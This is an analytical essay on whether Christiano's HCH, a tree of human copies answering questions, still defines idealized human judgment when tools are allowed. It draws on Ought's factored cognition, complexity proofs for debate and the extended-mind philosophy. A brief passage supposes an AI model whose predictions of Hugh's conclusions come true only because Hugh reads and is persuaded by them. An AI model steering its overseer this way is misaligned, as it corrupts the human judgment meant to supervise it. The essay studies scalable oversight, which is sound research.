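# Does HCH with tools still define idealized human judgment?

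## HCH, the tools it allows, and the argument that they displace human judgment

HCH is a thought experiment about what a person would conclude if they could think about a question for as long as it deserved, with any number of copies of themselves to help. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published it under that name in January 2016. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and is recursive, like the procedure it describes. Christiano wanted a goal that a powerful machine could safely pursue. In an earlier piece, he had reasoned that if a function returned the right answer to any question, one could ask it what the machine should do and have the machine do that. But a person's first answer to a hard question is often wrong, and the answer they would give after ideal reflection is hard to specify because nobody ever gets to do that reflection.

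His example is a man named Hugh, who owns a question-answering machine. When Hugh types in a question, the machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the same machine. The Hugh it imitates can therefore consult a Hugh of his own, who can consult another, and so on. These consultations form a tree. The Hugh at the top holds the original question and hands parts of it to copies below him, who each deliberate on their part and can hand pieces of it to copies of their own.

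The tree makes progress only if each copy of Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. If every copy passes his question down unchanged, nobody does any work. Ought, a research group that ran experiments on breaking large problems into pieces small enough for one person, gives a multiplication example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A worker has fifteen minutes to find 351 × 5019. She asks one copy for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950, has a third add those two numbers to 5,019, and replies 1,761,669. A mathematician in the tree could treat a conjecture the same way, by working out which lemmas would be enough to prove it and sending those lemmas to other copies.

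Christiano called HCH "our best way to precisely specify" a human's enlightened judgment, but added that it had plenty of problems and that he knew of nothing better. The version of the text in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* more bluntly calls it "a pretty problematic model" with few contenders. Since nobody can run HCH itself, Christiano also described approximations, such as a prediction algorithm that guesses what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm's guesses. He hoped these systems would be as capable as the underlying algorithm and would stay in line with the human's enlightened judgment, but he saw that these two goals are in tension. A more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect what the human cares about. Tools make that tension worse. If Hugh refuses every program and database, his answers remain his own, but he leaves many questions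 unanswered.

### Considered judgment

HCH had a more exact predecessor, which Christiano called considered judgment. A person has a computer containing a question Q, stored as a file of at most a gigabyte. They work on the question for a few days, then write their answer to a second file, A. The computer also has a function J, an oracle that reads any question file and immediately writes an answer file. While working, the person can call J as often as they like, and they don't need to know how it works.

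R[Q J] is the answer the person reaches on Q when J is available. If the same few days were replayed for every possible question, with the same person, surroundings and J, the answers would together define a new question-answering function, R[J]. R[J] should be at least as good as J, because the person has J's answers and several days to think.

The condition J = R[J] means that the oracle's answer to every question is already the answer the person would reach with the oracle's help, so more reflection of this kind changes nothing. Christiano says that such a J, called a fixed point, reflects the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists if J can randomize its answers, but there may be several, and some may be awful.

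Chess shows why we might expect good answers from this. To find out whether white wins from a given position, the person lists white's moves and asks J whether white still wins after each one. If the answer is yes for any move, white wins. The person can recognise checkmate unaided, so correct answers spread backwards from finished games to the opening (with some care about positions that repeat). An ordinary player who reasons this way judges perfectly who wins at chess.

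The activities allowed during those few days matter more to the question of tools than the equation does. Christiano lists "reasoning, programming, experimentation, conversation" and calls these the normal tools. In the detailed version, the person writes programs, runs an experiment and consults a friend between calls to J. If a tool is anything other than a copy of the person that supplies all or part of an answer, then considered judgment was HCH with tools from the start. The 2016 text, which describes Hugh alone with his machine, merely omits them. Anyone who thinks that tools spoil the standard is therefore objecting to the original definition, not to a later extension. The friend is an awkward case because he is as human as Hugh, but his contribution is no more Hugh's own thinking than a printout would be.

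### Strong HCH, and how tools connect to a tree

Christiano later extended the proposal in a different direction. In the 2016 version, now called weak HCH, a copy takes a question, returns an answer and disappears. In strong HCH, a deliberator can ask a copy follow-up questions and send messages that point to other copies, so one copy can set two others to debate a question and report their arguments. In an example from Ought, a deliberator asks a copy for the size of a football field and gets the answer 4,351 square metres, then asks the same copy "What about a soccer field?" and gets 7,140. The copy has to remember the first question to understand the second.

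Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes a further change that lets the copies read and write a shared external memory. Zhu says this lets the tree carry out any computation that a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can. Zhu thinks it could also let a Hugh who knows no calculus help design a rocket. The memory would hold the accumulated knowledge and the Hughs would work on it "much like ants in an ant colony", though Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about the details. Christiano now uses "HCH" without qualification to mean the strong kind.

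None of this is strictly a tool, since copies of Hugh wrote every line in the shared memory. But even without any added programs, the tree as a whole contains far more information than any one copy of Hugh knows.

Ought's taxonomy is most useful for describing how tools are plugged in, because it treats them as an engineering matter and shows what a worker would have in front of them. Each worker sees a workspace containing the question, the sub-questions so far with their answers, and a space for the reply. To give the worker outside computation, one can make the workspace a computational scratchpad, where code and its results sit next to notes, as in a Jupyter notebook. Or one can give them a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own desktop. Either way, the worker sees a window of fixed size, and anything else the computer holds stays out of sight unless someone looks for it.

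Ought's workspaces also allow pointers, labels that stand for a piece of data without displaying it. A worker can receive the question "What is #1 times #2?" and pass both labels on to someone else without learning what either number is. Pointers let people with fifteen minutes each handle a book or a list of a million items, but many workers can also pass data along without reading it.

Lookups are the simplest tool to add. For a Google search or a Wikipedia page, Ought suggests giving the worker a function that takes a query and returns the result. This treats the world as static, which is acceptable when the information changes slowly compared with the time the tree takes to run.

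Tools that change with every use, such as a conversation with a user or a computer that keeps its state from one worker to the next, are harder to include. If a thousand copies of the worker can all type on the same machine, they will interfere with one another. Ought offers two solutions. The first is a pointer that nobody can copy. A worker who passes it on loses access to it, and sending a message through it uses it up and returns a new one with the reply, so only one worker at a time can use the tool. The second keeps workers away from the live tool. They receive a transcript of the interaction so far and decide on the next message, someone outside the tree sends it, and the whole computation starts again with the longer transcript.

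R[Q J] has a definite value only because the person and the surroundings stay fixed while the question varies. If a tool's reply depends on who called it last, the answer to Q depends on the order in which the copies worked, and "what Hugh would conclude about Q" no longer refers to a single conclusion. Both repairs restore a definite value, but they have no bearing on whether the tool's output belongs in Hugh's judgment.

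In later work from the same group, a language model takes the place of the human deliberator. *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) shows readers how to build recursive question-answering out of language models, and in its chapter *Tool Use* the model itself runs web searches and Python code. This differs from HCH with tools because Christiano stipulates that Hugh's machine imitates Hugh perfectly, so whatever a copy contributes is Hugh's contribution by definition. No such stipulation applies to a language model, so if a deliberator consults one, it counts as a tool like any other.

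### What kind of claim HCH makes

Whether tools are a problem depends on what one wants HCH for. In his epistemological writing on HCH, Adam Shimi distinguishes three ways of reading it.

On one reading, HCH is a philosophical abstraction, an attempt to make loose intuitions about enlightened judgment simple and exact. Examples of these intuitions are that such judgment should take in many perspectives on a problem and should not shift without new information. On a second reading, HCH is an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than a pure ideal and less concrete than a training method. Shimi's example of a pure ideal is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, whose standard is what someone would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option and knew themselves well enough to catch their own biases. That standard gives a builder a goal but very little guidance on what to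 build, whereas HCH at least suggests a structure to approximate. On the third reading, HCH is a model of computation, used to study what the tree can compute when some basic computing step replaces the human.

A tool raises no problem in principle for HCH as a model of computation, because it is just one more basic step. People who treat HCH as an alignment scheme already assume that it is the right target, and they ask whether the tool is safe and whether the system can compete without it.

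The worry about displacement applies to HCH as a philosophical abstraction, where the question is whether it defines the right target. Both HCH and Coherent Extrapolated Volition assume a set of improvements (more time, more information, more consistency) that would make a person's judgment good enough to serve as a standard. One can test such a proposal by looking for a case where nobody would accept its result as enlightened judgment. Shimi cites an example from Joe Collman, whose argument about debate also applies to HCH. A sufficiently altruistic Hugh might ignore the question in front of him and reply with something more valuable to the world, such as a cure for a disease, which would not be his enlightened judgment on the question.

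### The argument

Put as an argument, the worry about tools has three premises.

1. In HCH with tools, answers to questions of value depend on outputs that no person in the tree produced or checked.
2. Where a judgment depends on such outputs, its content comes from the tool and from whoever chose it.
3. A process defines idealized human judgment only if the content of its answers comes from human reflection.

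Therefore HCH with tools does not define idealized human judgment.

"Questions of value" are questions about what is good or what someone ought to do. The restriction to them is sensible because no one objects to using a calculator to work out 351 × 5019.

The first premise has a precedent that doesn't involve tools. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) pressed Christiano on what a large tree of short-lived workers would look like. Christiano described people who live for a single day and route messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces fluent Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, without understanding a word. Yudkowsky pointed out that the man has no way to express his own taste in restaurant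 orders. Likewise, if the tree works out advanced mathematics that no worker in it understands, the workers' good intentions have no obvious way to influence what the tree does with it. He suspected that such a tree could do advanced work only by running, in effect, the code of an artificial intelligence that none of its members understood.

Christiano accepted these as legitimate difficulties but replied that he had never relied on good parts adding up to a good whole. He argued that trouble comes from particular optimization pressures inside a system, and that the scheme works only if the tree can gain capability without creating those pressures. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and he hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

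Yudkowsky's challenge supports the argument that tools displace human judgment, but it also applies to HCH without tools. If each Hugh asks ten questions, ten levels of copies already come to more than a billion Hughs, and none of them will survey the whole. If the answers are no longer Hugh's because no copy has that overview, then HCH fails even without tools. An objection to tools in particular has to rest on the narrower claim that a person carries out each step in a tree of copies, whereas a program removes even that. It is doubtful how much this difference matters, because a big enough tree can also work through a program by hand.

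The premise is also slightly overstated. Hugh is allowed to use tools but doesn't have to rely on them, and a cautious Hugh can refuse any output he can't check. Ought describes a command that turns the tree's entire computation into data that other copies can inspect. A copy could ask, for example, whether any step searched through more than a million possibilities. But Ought also expects reasoning about large computations to be hard, for the same reason that the original problem was hard. Some unchecked outputs will get through in any tree that does ambitious work, which is probably enough to support the first premise.

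The second premise draws its appeal from cases like these. Christiano conceded that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. If the child could also call a good economic model, the answers might improve enormously, but it would be strange to credit the child with better judgment for merely handing over the output. The credit belongs to the economists who built the model and the adult who installed it. Discussions of HCH include a similar case with adults, in which a research team led by Alice writes a manual on how to break down questions and hires Bob to apply it. Bob is human and does all the work, but if the results are trustworthy, Alice's team deserves most of the credit. Bob is needed only because a table of every question and its breakdown would be too big to write out.

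The third premise depends on the claim that HCH "defines" Hugh's enlightened judgment, rather than tracking it as a thermometer tracks the temperature. The temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer, so any accurate instrument would do, and it doesn't matter where its readings get their content. But if HCH is read as a philosophical abstraction, an answer counts as Hugh's enlightened judgment because the tree would give it, and there is no separate fact for the tree to find. On that reading, it is fair to ask where the answers get their content, since a process that takes its answers from elsewhere can hardly be what makes them Hugh's. Someone who thinks that questions of value have correct answers independent of anyone's reflection, and wants HCH only as a way of finding them, has no reason to accept the premise.

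Suppose a town asks HCH whether to build a flood wall that would protect forty houses but dry out a marsh. One copy of Hugh runs an ordinary hydrological model, which predicts a serious flood every ten years without the wall. No copy wrote the model or worked through its equations. The answer depends on the model's output, because the tree would have advised against building if the prediction had been one flood in five hundred years. But Hugh judged that flooded homes are bad, that the marsh has some value, and that protecting forty houses from a flood every decade outweighs losing it, while the model supplied only the flood frequency. The second premise therefore wrongly implies that the answer's content comes from the model and whoever chose it.

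Here the argument moves from "depends partly on" to "comes from" without justification. The change in wording would do no harm if a Hugh instead pasted the town's whole question into an AI model, received a fluent case for building, and sent it up the tree as his answer. The weighing of houses against marsh would then come from the AI model, and the second premise would be true in this case. Both this tree and the original follow the rules of HCH with tools, and both may give the same advice.

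The machine's share of the work does not show whether a tool aids human judgment or displaces it. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (2025) considers measures of augmentation that compare the machine's share of the thinking with the human's, and notes that as the machine's share approaches everything there is "in the limit, no human to augment". But the human share is easy to inflate in HCH. If a million Hughs check the spelling in an essay written by the AI model, the human share rises, though the judgment in the essay is still the model's. Having a person at the top does not help much either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) criticizes several methods for supervising AI, including iterated amplification (Christiano's proposal for approximating HCH by training), because they "all bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail". That judgment can fail, for example, when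 Hugh passes along something he has not understood.

The third premise might be adjusted to make up for the second. If it requires all the content of a judgment to come from reflection, no human judgment qualifies, since even a doctor who reads a blood test before advising a patient would fail. If it requires only some of the content to come from reflection, even the pasted answer qualifies, because a copy of Hugh decided whom to ask. The argument therefore needs a rule about which contributions may come from outside. A reasonable first attempt is the distinction *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* draws between handing over routine computation, which frees people to think, and handing over evaluative judgment, which erodes the abilities that made their contribution valuable. The flood frequency is routine computation and the pasted essay is evaluative judgment, but many outputs involve both.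 If the hydrological model reports expected damage in money, for example, whoever built it has already put a price on the houses, and quite possibly none on the marsh, before any copy of Hugh reads the figure.

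## Computation: what a program adds to a tree of human deliberators

The simplest tool to test is a program that only calculates. It holds no data of its own, so its output depends entirely on its rules and on what a copy of Hugh types in. For this kind of tool, defenders of HCH have a strong reply to the first premise, that answers depend on outputs no person in the tree produced or checked. They can argue that a large enough tree of people could work out by hand anything the program can. On this emulation argument, a computer makes the tree faster but doesn't let it reach any new answers.

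### Running a program by hand

Christiano made the argument when he introduced considered judgment. If someone asks Hugh for the result of any computation C that fits in a gigabyte of memory, Hugh carries out one step, which turns C into a slightly more advanced computation C′, and asks his machine for the result of C′. The copy who receives that question does the same. Eventually a copy finds that the program has finished, reads off the answer and sends it back up the tree. If every copy performs his one step correctly, the answer at the top is correct too, however long the program ran. Hugh's considered judgment about who wins at chess is likewise already perfect, so a program that searches every line of play to the end would add nothing to it.

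A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a short table of rules for what to write, where to move and which internal state to enter next. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. In Ought's construction, each worker performs one step of such a machine. The tape is a linked list in which every cell has pointers to its neighbours, so the worker needs to see only one cell. She reads it, looks up the rule, writes a symbol and passes the pointer on. This takes far less than fifteen minutes, and she doesn't need to know what the program is for.

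The multiplication example can go down to this level as well. The copy who has to find 300 × 5019 can ask for 3 × 5019 and add two zeros. The next copy works digit by digit: 3 × 9 is 27, so write 7 and carry 2; 3 × 1 plus the carried 2 is 5; 3 × 0 is 0; 3 × 5 is 15. The result is 15,057, and the tree has reached the times tables a child learns at school. A computer can take another route. In binary, 351 is 256 + 64 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, so the machine adds seven copies of 5019, each doubled the right number of times:

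1,284,864 + 321,216 + 80,304 + 40,152 + 20,076 + 10,038 + 5,019 = 1,761,669.

Copies of Hugh could also use this method if somebody explained it to them. Either way, the tree is only reporting the product, which is the same whoever calculates it. If a tree replied 1,761,659, people would look for the mistake rather than conclude that Hugh's enlightened judgment had settled on a different product.

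A defender can argue that the calculator is harmless because we could replace each program call in a tree with a subtree of people who run the same program by hand. The copies above the call would receive the same number, so they would reason as before and the final answer wouldn't change. If the tree made only of people defines Hugh's idealized judgment, it is hard to see why the tree with the computer wouldn't. The first premise is still literally true, since no person produced the output, but on this argument it doesn't affect whether the tree defines Hugh's idealized judgment.

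A critic can agree that nothing is lost when a chip replaces Hugh at a step where he only looks up a rule and writes down a symbol. The critic's objection is that Hugh wasn't exercising judgment at that step in the first place. Anna, who is as careful as Hugh but disagrees with him about politics, children and marshes, would write the same symbol, so the answer doesn't reflect Hugh's own views. If a program's verdict on a question of value would be foreign to Hugh when a computer produces it, it is just as foreign when ten billion Hughs produce it with pencils. The worry that programs displace Hugh's judgment then applies to HCH even without tools.

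The two conclusions are compatible. The emulation argument shows only that either both trees define Hugh's idealized judgment or neither does, and which is true depends on the program. Multiplication doesn't require Hugh's judgment, so a program that multiplies doesn't replace any of it. But a program that scores flood walls using weights its author typed in replaces some of Hugh's judgment with the author's, even if copies of Hugh run it by hand. The weighing becomes Hugh's only if some copy looks at the weights and decides whether he agrees with them.

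### Where the emulation argument runs out

HCH is defined by what Hugh *would* answer, whereas the emulation argument concerns what a tree *could* compute with the right instructions, which somebody has to think of first. Hugh might run a simulation of the river on a whim if he had a laptop, but would never think of setting one up with only a pencil. The computer then changes the tree's answer, even though the tree could have computed the same answer without it. Christiano's version reduces this difference, because Hugh can consult his own considered judgment about which method to use and can search through possibilities by brute force. Some difference remains, because he still has to recognise a good method when he finds one.

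Memory is another limit, because a program that needs more than a gigabyte can't fit in a single question. Pointers remove this limit, since each copy then handles only a small piece of the program's state.

Loops are harder to handle because the consistency condition may not settle the answer. Suppose a program alternates forever between states A and B. The copy asked how A ends asks about B, and the copy asked how B ends asks about A. Considered judgment requires only that J = R[J], which here means that both questions get the same answer, so "yes" and "no" both satisfy it. A real computer would keep running and print nothing, and Hugh would eventually suspect a problem. Christiano noticed the same problem with repeated chess positions, where a carelessly designed tree could give a drawn game any value. The usual fix is to number the steps, so that a question about step 5,000 leads only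 to questions about step 4,999. But Hugh then needs to know in advance how many steps are enough, and no general method can determine that for every program.

Errors also build up. Ought observes that the chance of at least one failed call rises with the number of calls, so a tree has to become more reliable as it becomes more capable. Suppose each copy gets one step in a thousand wrong. A program of a thousand steps then comes out right about 37% of the time, and a program of a million steps essentially never does. If three copies do each step and the majority wins, the error rate falls to about three in a million, but a million-step program still has only a 5% chance of coming out right. With five copies per step, the chance is about 99%.

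This works only if the copies make their mistakes independently, and copies of one man in the same room with the same question may well make the same mistake. Christiano thought that careful people could remove errors faster than they introduced them, though he offered this as an intuition. The computer improves the standard here because Hugh meant to multiply, and a machine that multiplies reliably does what he meant more faithfully than a million tired copies of him would.

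### Deliberators who see only a few words

The emulation argument shows that people can do the work of a program. It gives no reason to think that a person's work can be done in small steps, which is the subject of two objections from 2018.

They arose from a security measure. Christiano feared that some input, such as a manipulative argument or a blackmail threat, could corrupt one copy, who would then corrupt the others. A possible defence is to show each copy too little information to contain anything dangerous. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Saunders calculated that limits in this range would let a copy see any phrase of two to seven words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, or six to twenty-four pixels of a coarse grey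 image.

When the possible inputs are that few, a lookup table of the person's reply to each one could in principle replace the person. Saunders's practical rule was that anyone who doubts a tree of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that a tree of such people could. He thought a system trained on this tree could no longer accurately be described as learning to reason from humans, because people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the system would learn from their rules.

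Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, used translation to explain what is lost when a task is split up. A skilled translator's knowledge is stored in her brain somewhat as a neural network's is stored in its weights, and she can use it only by reading a whole sentence in context. If the tree cuts the sentence into fragments, no copy can use what she knows. Dai suspected that the same holds for understanding a request and for judging how to balance a user's various wants. The fragments would go to people who take everything too literally and miss ambiguities. He called them "human transistors" and asked why anyone would employ them when a computer could run the same algorithm.

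Christiano gave two reasons. The algorithm might be correct but too slow to use, and his training method could turn it into something fast enough. And even with tiny inputs, a person can do more than hand-written code can. He thought the speed advantage mattered more. Dai replied that in that case the scheme doesn't need a human, only an algorithm to start from. Christiano didn't dispute this, and put the chance of that scenario at about 50% if his approach works. The speed advantage may be enough to defend the training method, but it is no reason to attribute the answers to the person whose copies carried out the steps.

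Christiano sketched how a tree might translate a sentence. One copy splits the sentence in two at every possible point, others list the plausible meanings of each half, and others judge which combinations make sense. Dai offered an ambiguous test sentence about unruly pupils, some of whom could not keep still for more than a few seconds. The procedure found one reading easily, but Christiano admitted that the other reading Dai had in mind would take a much deeper search, perhaps through a large database of usage. He accepted that splitting up tasks loses some abilities, but hoped the tree could relearn them from outside sources. A tree could also recover a translator's skill by simulating her brain cell by cell, but it would need a scan of her brain, which is information about the world that computation alone cannot supply.

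The few-word limit belongs to HCH as an alignment scheme. In the thought experiment, Hugh has several days and a gigabyte of text. At 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day, he would read about half a million words in three days, or roughly 0.3% of a full file. But weighing forty houses against a marsh doesn't need a gigabyte. One copy can read a page about each and decide. If a tree, even one without a computer, breaks that decision into steps too small for anyone to see both sides, it has to replace Hugh's sense of which matters more with an explicit rule, and the rule then determines the answer.

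### What the tree can compute

Complexity theory makes the emulation argument precise. It sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they need grows with the length of the question. P contains the problems a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains the problems a program can solve in exponential time, which include everything in PSPACE.

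Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, modelled the human as someone who can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and assumed that the AI imitates the human perfectly. He then looked for strategies that would let the human get correct answers to harder problems. He proved that weak HCH can solve at least every problem in PSPACE. In the proof, each copy of the human receives the whole tape of a Turing machine, performs one step and passes the new tape to the next copy. The tape is always short enough to copy because the Turing machine uses only polynomial memory.

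Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, strengthens the result by changing the questions so that no copy holds the tape any more. One copy is asked, "What state is the machine in at step *i*, and what symbol is under its head?" He asks what the state and the nearby symbols were at step *i* − 1, then applies the machine's rule. Other copies answer questions about single cells of the tape, also by asking about the previous step. The number 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 31 digits to write, so a short question can refer to a step in a computation too long for anyone to write out. With pointers, as in strong HCH, the tree can decide any problem that some program is guaranteed to decide in finite time.

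Debate is a related proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them. Hubinger's updated list puts it at PSPACE, or at the larger class NEXP if the judge can cross-examine the debaters. All of these figures are lower bounds and assume flawless play. In the comments on the original post, one reader objected that P is a poor model of a person, because he could solve a small instance of a notoriously hard logic problem but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, though that task is in P. Another pointed out that physical machines probably can't solve problems outside P, so nobody will build the perfect systems these proofs describe. This is a serious problem for an alignment scheme, but it matters much less if the goal is only a definition.

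Under these theorems, HCH and HCH with a computer are equivalent, because a human who can already solve everything in P gains nothing from a program that runs in polynomial time. The theorems also support the critic's argument, because the human's strategy in the HCH proofs is to look up a rule and apply it. Anna could do this as well as Hugh, and the tree would solve the same complexity classes, so the results can't show that a tree extends Hugh's judgment in particular.

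### Human judgment as an oracle

Other models represent human judgment separately from computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats judgment as an oracle, a black box that a computation can query but not inspect. The computation represents a set of instructions in ordinary language, and it calls the oracle whenever it needs a human verdict. The paper's motivating example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to check every draft an AI model produces.

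Two AI systems compete over the result. One writes out the whole computation, including its prediction of the human's answer at each call. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the human judges that step. In the simplest setting, where human answers don't vary at random, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of questions put to the human stays constant however long the computation runs. For a computation with T steps and S cells of memory, the honest debater needs time on the order of T log T and the verifier S log T. The debaters must be able to write reasoning that a person with enough time could check. They must also predict human answers, because a real person answers only the verifier's questions during training and none afterward.

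The number of calls to Hugh measures how much checking he does, but his contribution includes all the answers he would have given if asked. Suppose the instructions for the flood wall are to ask Hugh, for each of the forty households, whether the harm of a flood outweighs that household's share of the harm to the marsh, and to build if more than twenty answers are yes. One debater writes down forty answers and a total. The other challenges the answer for house 17, and Hugh judges only that one. The correct result is still the one he would have reached by answering all forty questions. If he would say no to thirty of them, the correct recommendation is not to build, even though he might still be asked only once.

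In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) make the same point with proofs about how many bits a judge must read. One debater states the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and the other points to a gate that looks wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, so a circuit with about a billion gates needs 33. They also show that if the result depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* of them. A judge who reads only 33 bits in any one debate can therefore settle a question that depends on billions of bits, because different challenges direct him to different parts of the circuit.

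*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) needs only one prover, instead of two debaters, if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a few of the human answers change. Without some such condition, the result can depend on every answer being right, and the verifier would have to check them all. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and suggests rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. No single human answer matters much in a robust computation, but the answers together still determine the output.

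Counting calls can also overstate the human contribution. In the 2023 model, the oracle stands for human judgment "along with any other external black-box feedback", which includes search results and camera readings, so a call to the oracle need not reach a person. The count also leaves out value judgments made in writing the instructions, because those use no oracle calls. For example, the rule that the wall goes up if more than twenty households come out ahead counts every household equally, however badly the flood would hurt it.

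## Deference: when a judgment reached with a tool is still one's own

Hugh did not write the rule that the flood wall should be built if it would leave more than twenty households better off. Suppose he reads the rule, notices that it counts a damp cellar the same as a flooded bedroom, and changes it to give worse floods more weight. Most of the rule is still someone else's work, but he now endorses it in a way he didn't before. The second premise of the argument, that the content of such a judgment comes from the tool and whoever chose it, doesn't account for this difference. To test the premise, we need to separate the ways Hugh can depend on a tool.

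Hugh can use a tool for a step he could do himself, as when he types 351 × 5019 into a calculator. He can also rely on an output he didn't work out, after testing it in a way that might have exposed a mistake. The product should be near 350 × 5000, or 1,750,000. The digits of 351 add up to 9, so 351 is a multiple of 9 and the product must be one too. The digits of the calculator's answer, 1,761,669, add up to 36, which is a multiple of 9, so it passes. The wrong answer 1,761,659 gives 35 and fails. If the calculator had swapped the last two digits, the sum would still be 36 and Hugh wouldn't notice the mistake. He can test the hydrological model in a similar way, by giving it the rainfall of the past sixty years and comparing the floods it predicts with the town's records.

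Or he can defer, which means accepting an answer because of its source, without being able to check it or see why it is right.

Whether a deliberator uses a tool or defers to it depends on whether he, or some copy he can ask, can check the output he acts on or see why it is right. So one person can defer to a tool that another merely uses. A copy who had never learned to multiply, for example, would be deferring to the calculator. Asking only what the whole tree could do would be too generous, because the tree can run any program by hand, and every program would then count as mere use.

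The premise is about outputs that nobody in the tree produced or checked, so its scope depends on what counts as a check. If Hugh has to verify every equation, the hydrological model is unchecked, and so is most of what any educated person believes. If the model's record over sixty years of floods is enough, the premise doesn't apply to checked reliance.

### Two men and their thermometers

Philosophers of knowledge have long argued about people who get right answers from sources they can't vouch for. *On Mr Truetemp’s Lack of Virtue* discusses a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1990. A surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the reading. Truetemp doesn't know about the device, and although he is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, he never looks at a thermometer. One day he thinks that it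 is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows this, because Truetemp has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable.

Lehrer was arguing against process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* argues that Truetemp has a reliable process but no skill. An archer becomes skilled through practice and instruction, whereas Truetemp has never practised anything. He also shows no curiosity about where his thoughts come from, though he isn't to blame for that, because the surgery caused it too. This matters for HCH because a tool that made Hugh less inclined to check it would leave him feeling as sure as before.

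The second case comes from Pritchard's *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012). Temp judges the temperature of his room by a thermometer that, unknown to him, is broken and fluctuates at random. A hidden helper controls the thermostat and, whenever Temp looks, makes the room match the reading. Temp is therefore always right, and not by luck. Pritchard still denies that he knows the temperature, because the room follows the thermometer instead of the thermometer following the room.

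Something similar could happen in HCH. Suppose an AI model predicts what Hugh will conclude about the marsh and is always right, because Hugh reads each prediction first and is persuaded by it. The model's perfect record would not be evidence that it had discovered what Hugh thinks.

Pritchard himself holds that a belief must meet two conditions to be knowledge. It must be safe, meaning that someone who forms beliefs in this way could not easily have gone wrong, and it must come from the person's cognitive ability. He takes an ability to be a reliable disposition that works together with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. The person needn't be able to state reasons for the belief. He uses the standard example of the chicken-sexer, who correctly sorts chicks by sex without being able to say how. In a later essay, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology* summarises,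 Pritchard applies the same idea to devices and asks whether the person has integrated the device into their cognitive character.

By this standard, Hugh can know the flood frequency without understanding the model's equations. He has integrated the model if he would notice it predicting a flood at the top of a hill and ask another copy what had gone wrong. His reliance on the model is then checked, and he deserves some of the credit for the answer. Internalists think that a knower also needs reasons they can reflect on, and a copy who has seen the sixty-year comparison has such a reason.

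### Otto's notebook

Another reply to the premise is that the tool may be part of Hugh. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to choose the button, while turning it in one's head takes about 1,000. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit. If a neural implant did the turning, people would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason not to call it thinking when a button does it.

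Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes there too. They held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. A twin of Otto with an identical brain, but with 51st Street written in his notebook by mistake, has a different belief and walks to a different place.

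They listed four features that make the notebook a clear case. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is there. They were unsure whether the last feature is necessary, and they thought the Internet would probably lack several of the four.

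The shared memory in some versions of HCH fits this list well, because copies of Hugh wrote every line. The hydrological model fits it poorly, because Hugh never endorsed its forecasts before he read them. But Truetemp's implant has the first three features: it is always with him, its readings come without effort, and he accepts them without reflection. If past endorsement is optional, the implant is part of his mind even though he has never heard of it, and its readings are his own beliefs.

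The requirement of automatic endorsement has an even odder consequence for HCH. Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* quotes a later formulation by Clark, on which the person should not usually scrutinize the information critically. Hugh would then make his hydrological model less a part of himself by testing it against old floods, and would make an AI model his own by believing all of its output. But an answer expresses Hugh's judgment more when he has tested the tool than when he simply believes it.

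Adams and Aizawa reject the whole approach. They argue that a thing can be closely connected to a system without being part of it. Nerve cells, for example, trigger the contraction of a muscle but are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that something is part of a system because it is connected to that system. In their view, whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is, and a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't derive from social convention, unlike the content of stop signs and fuel gauges. They concede that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

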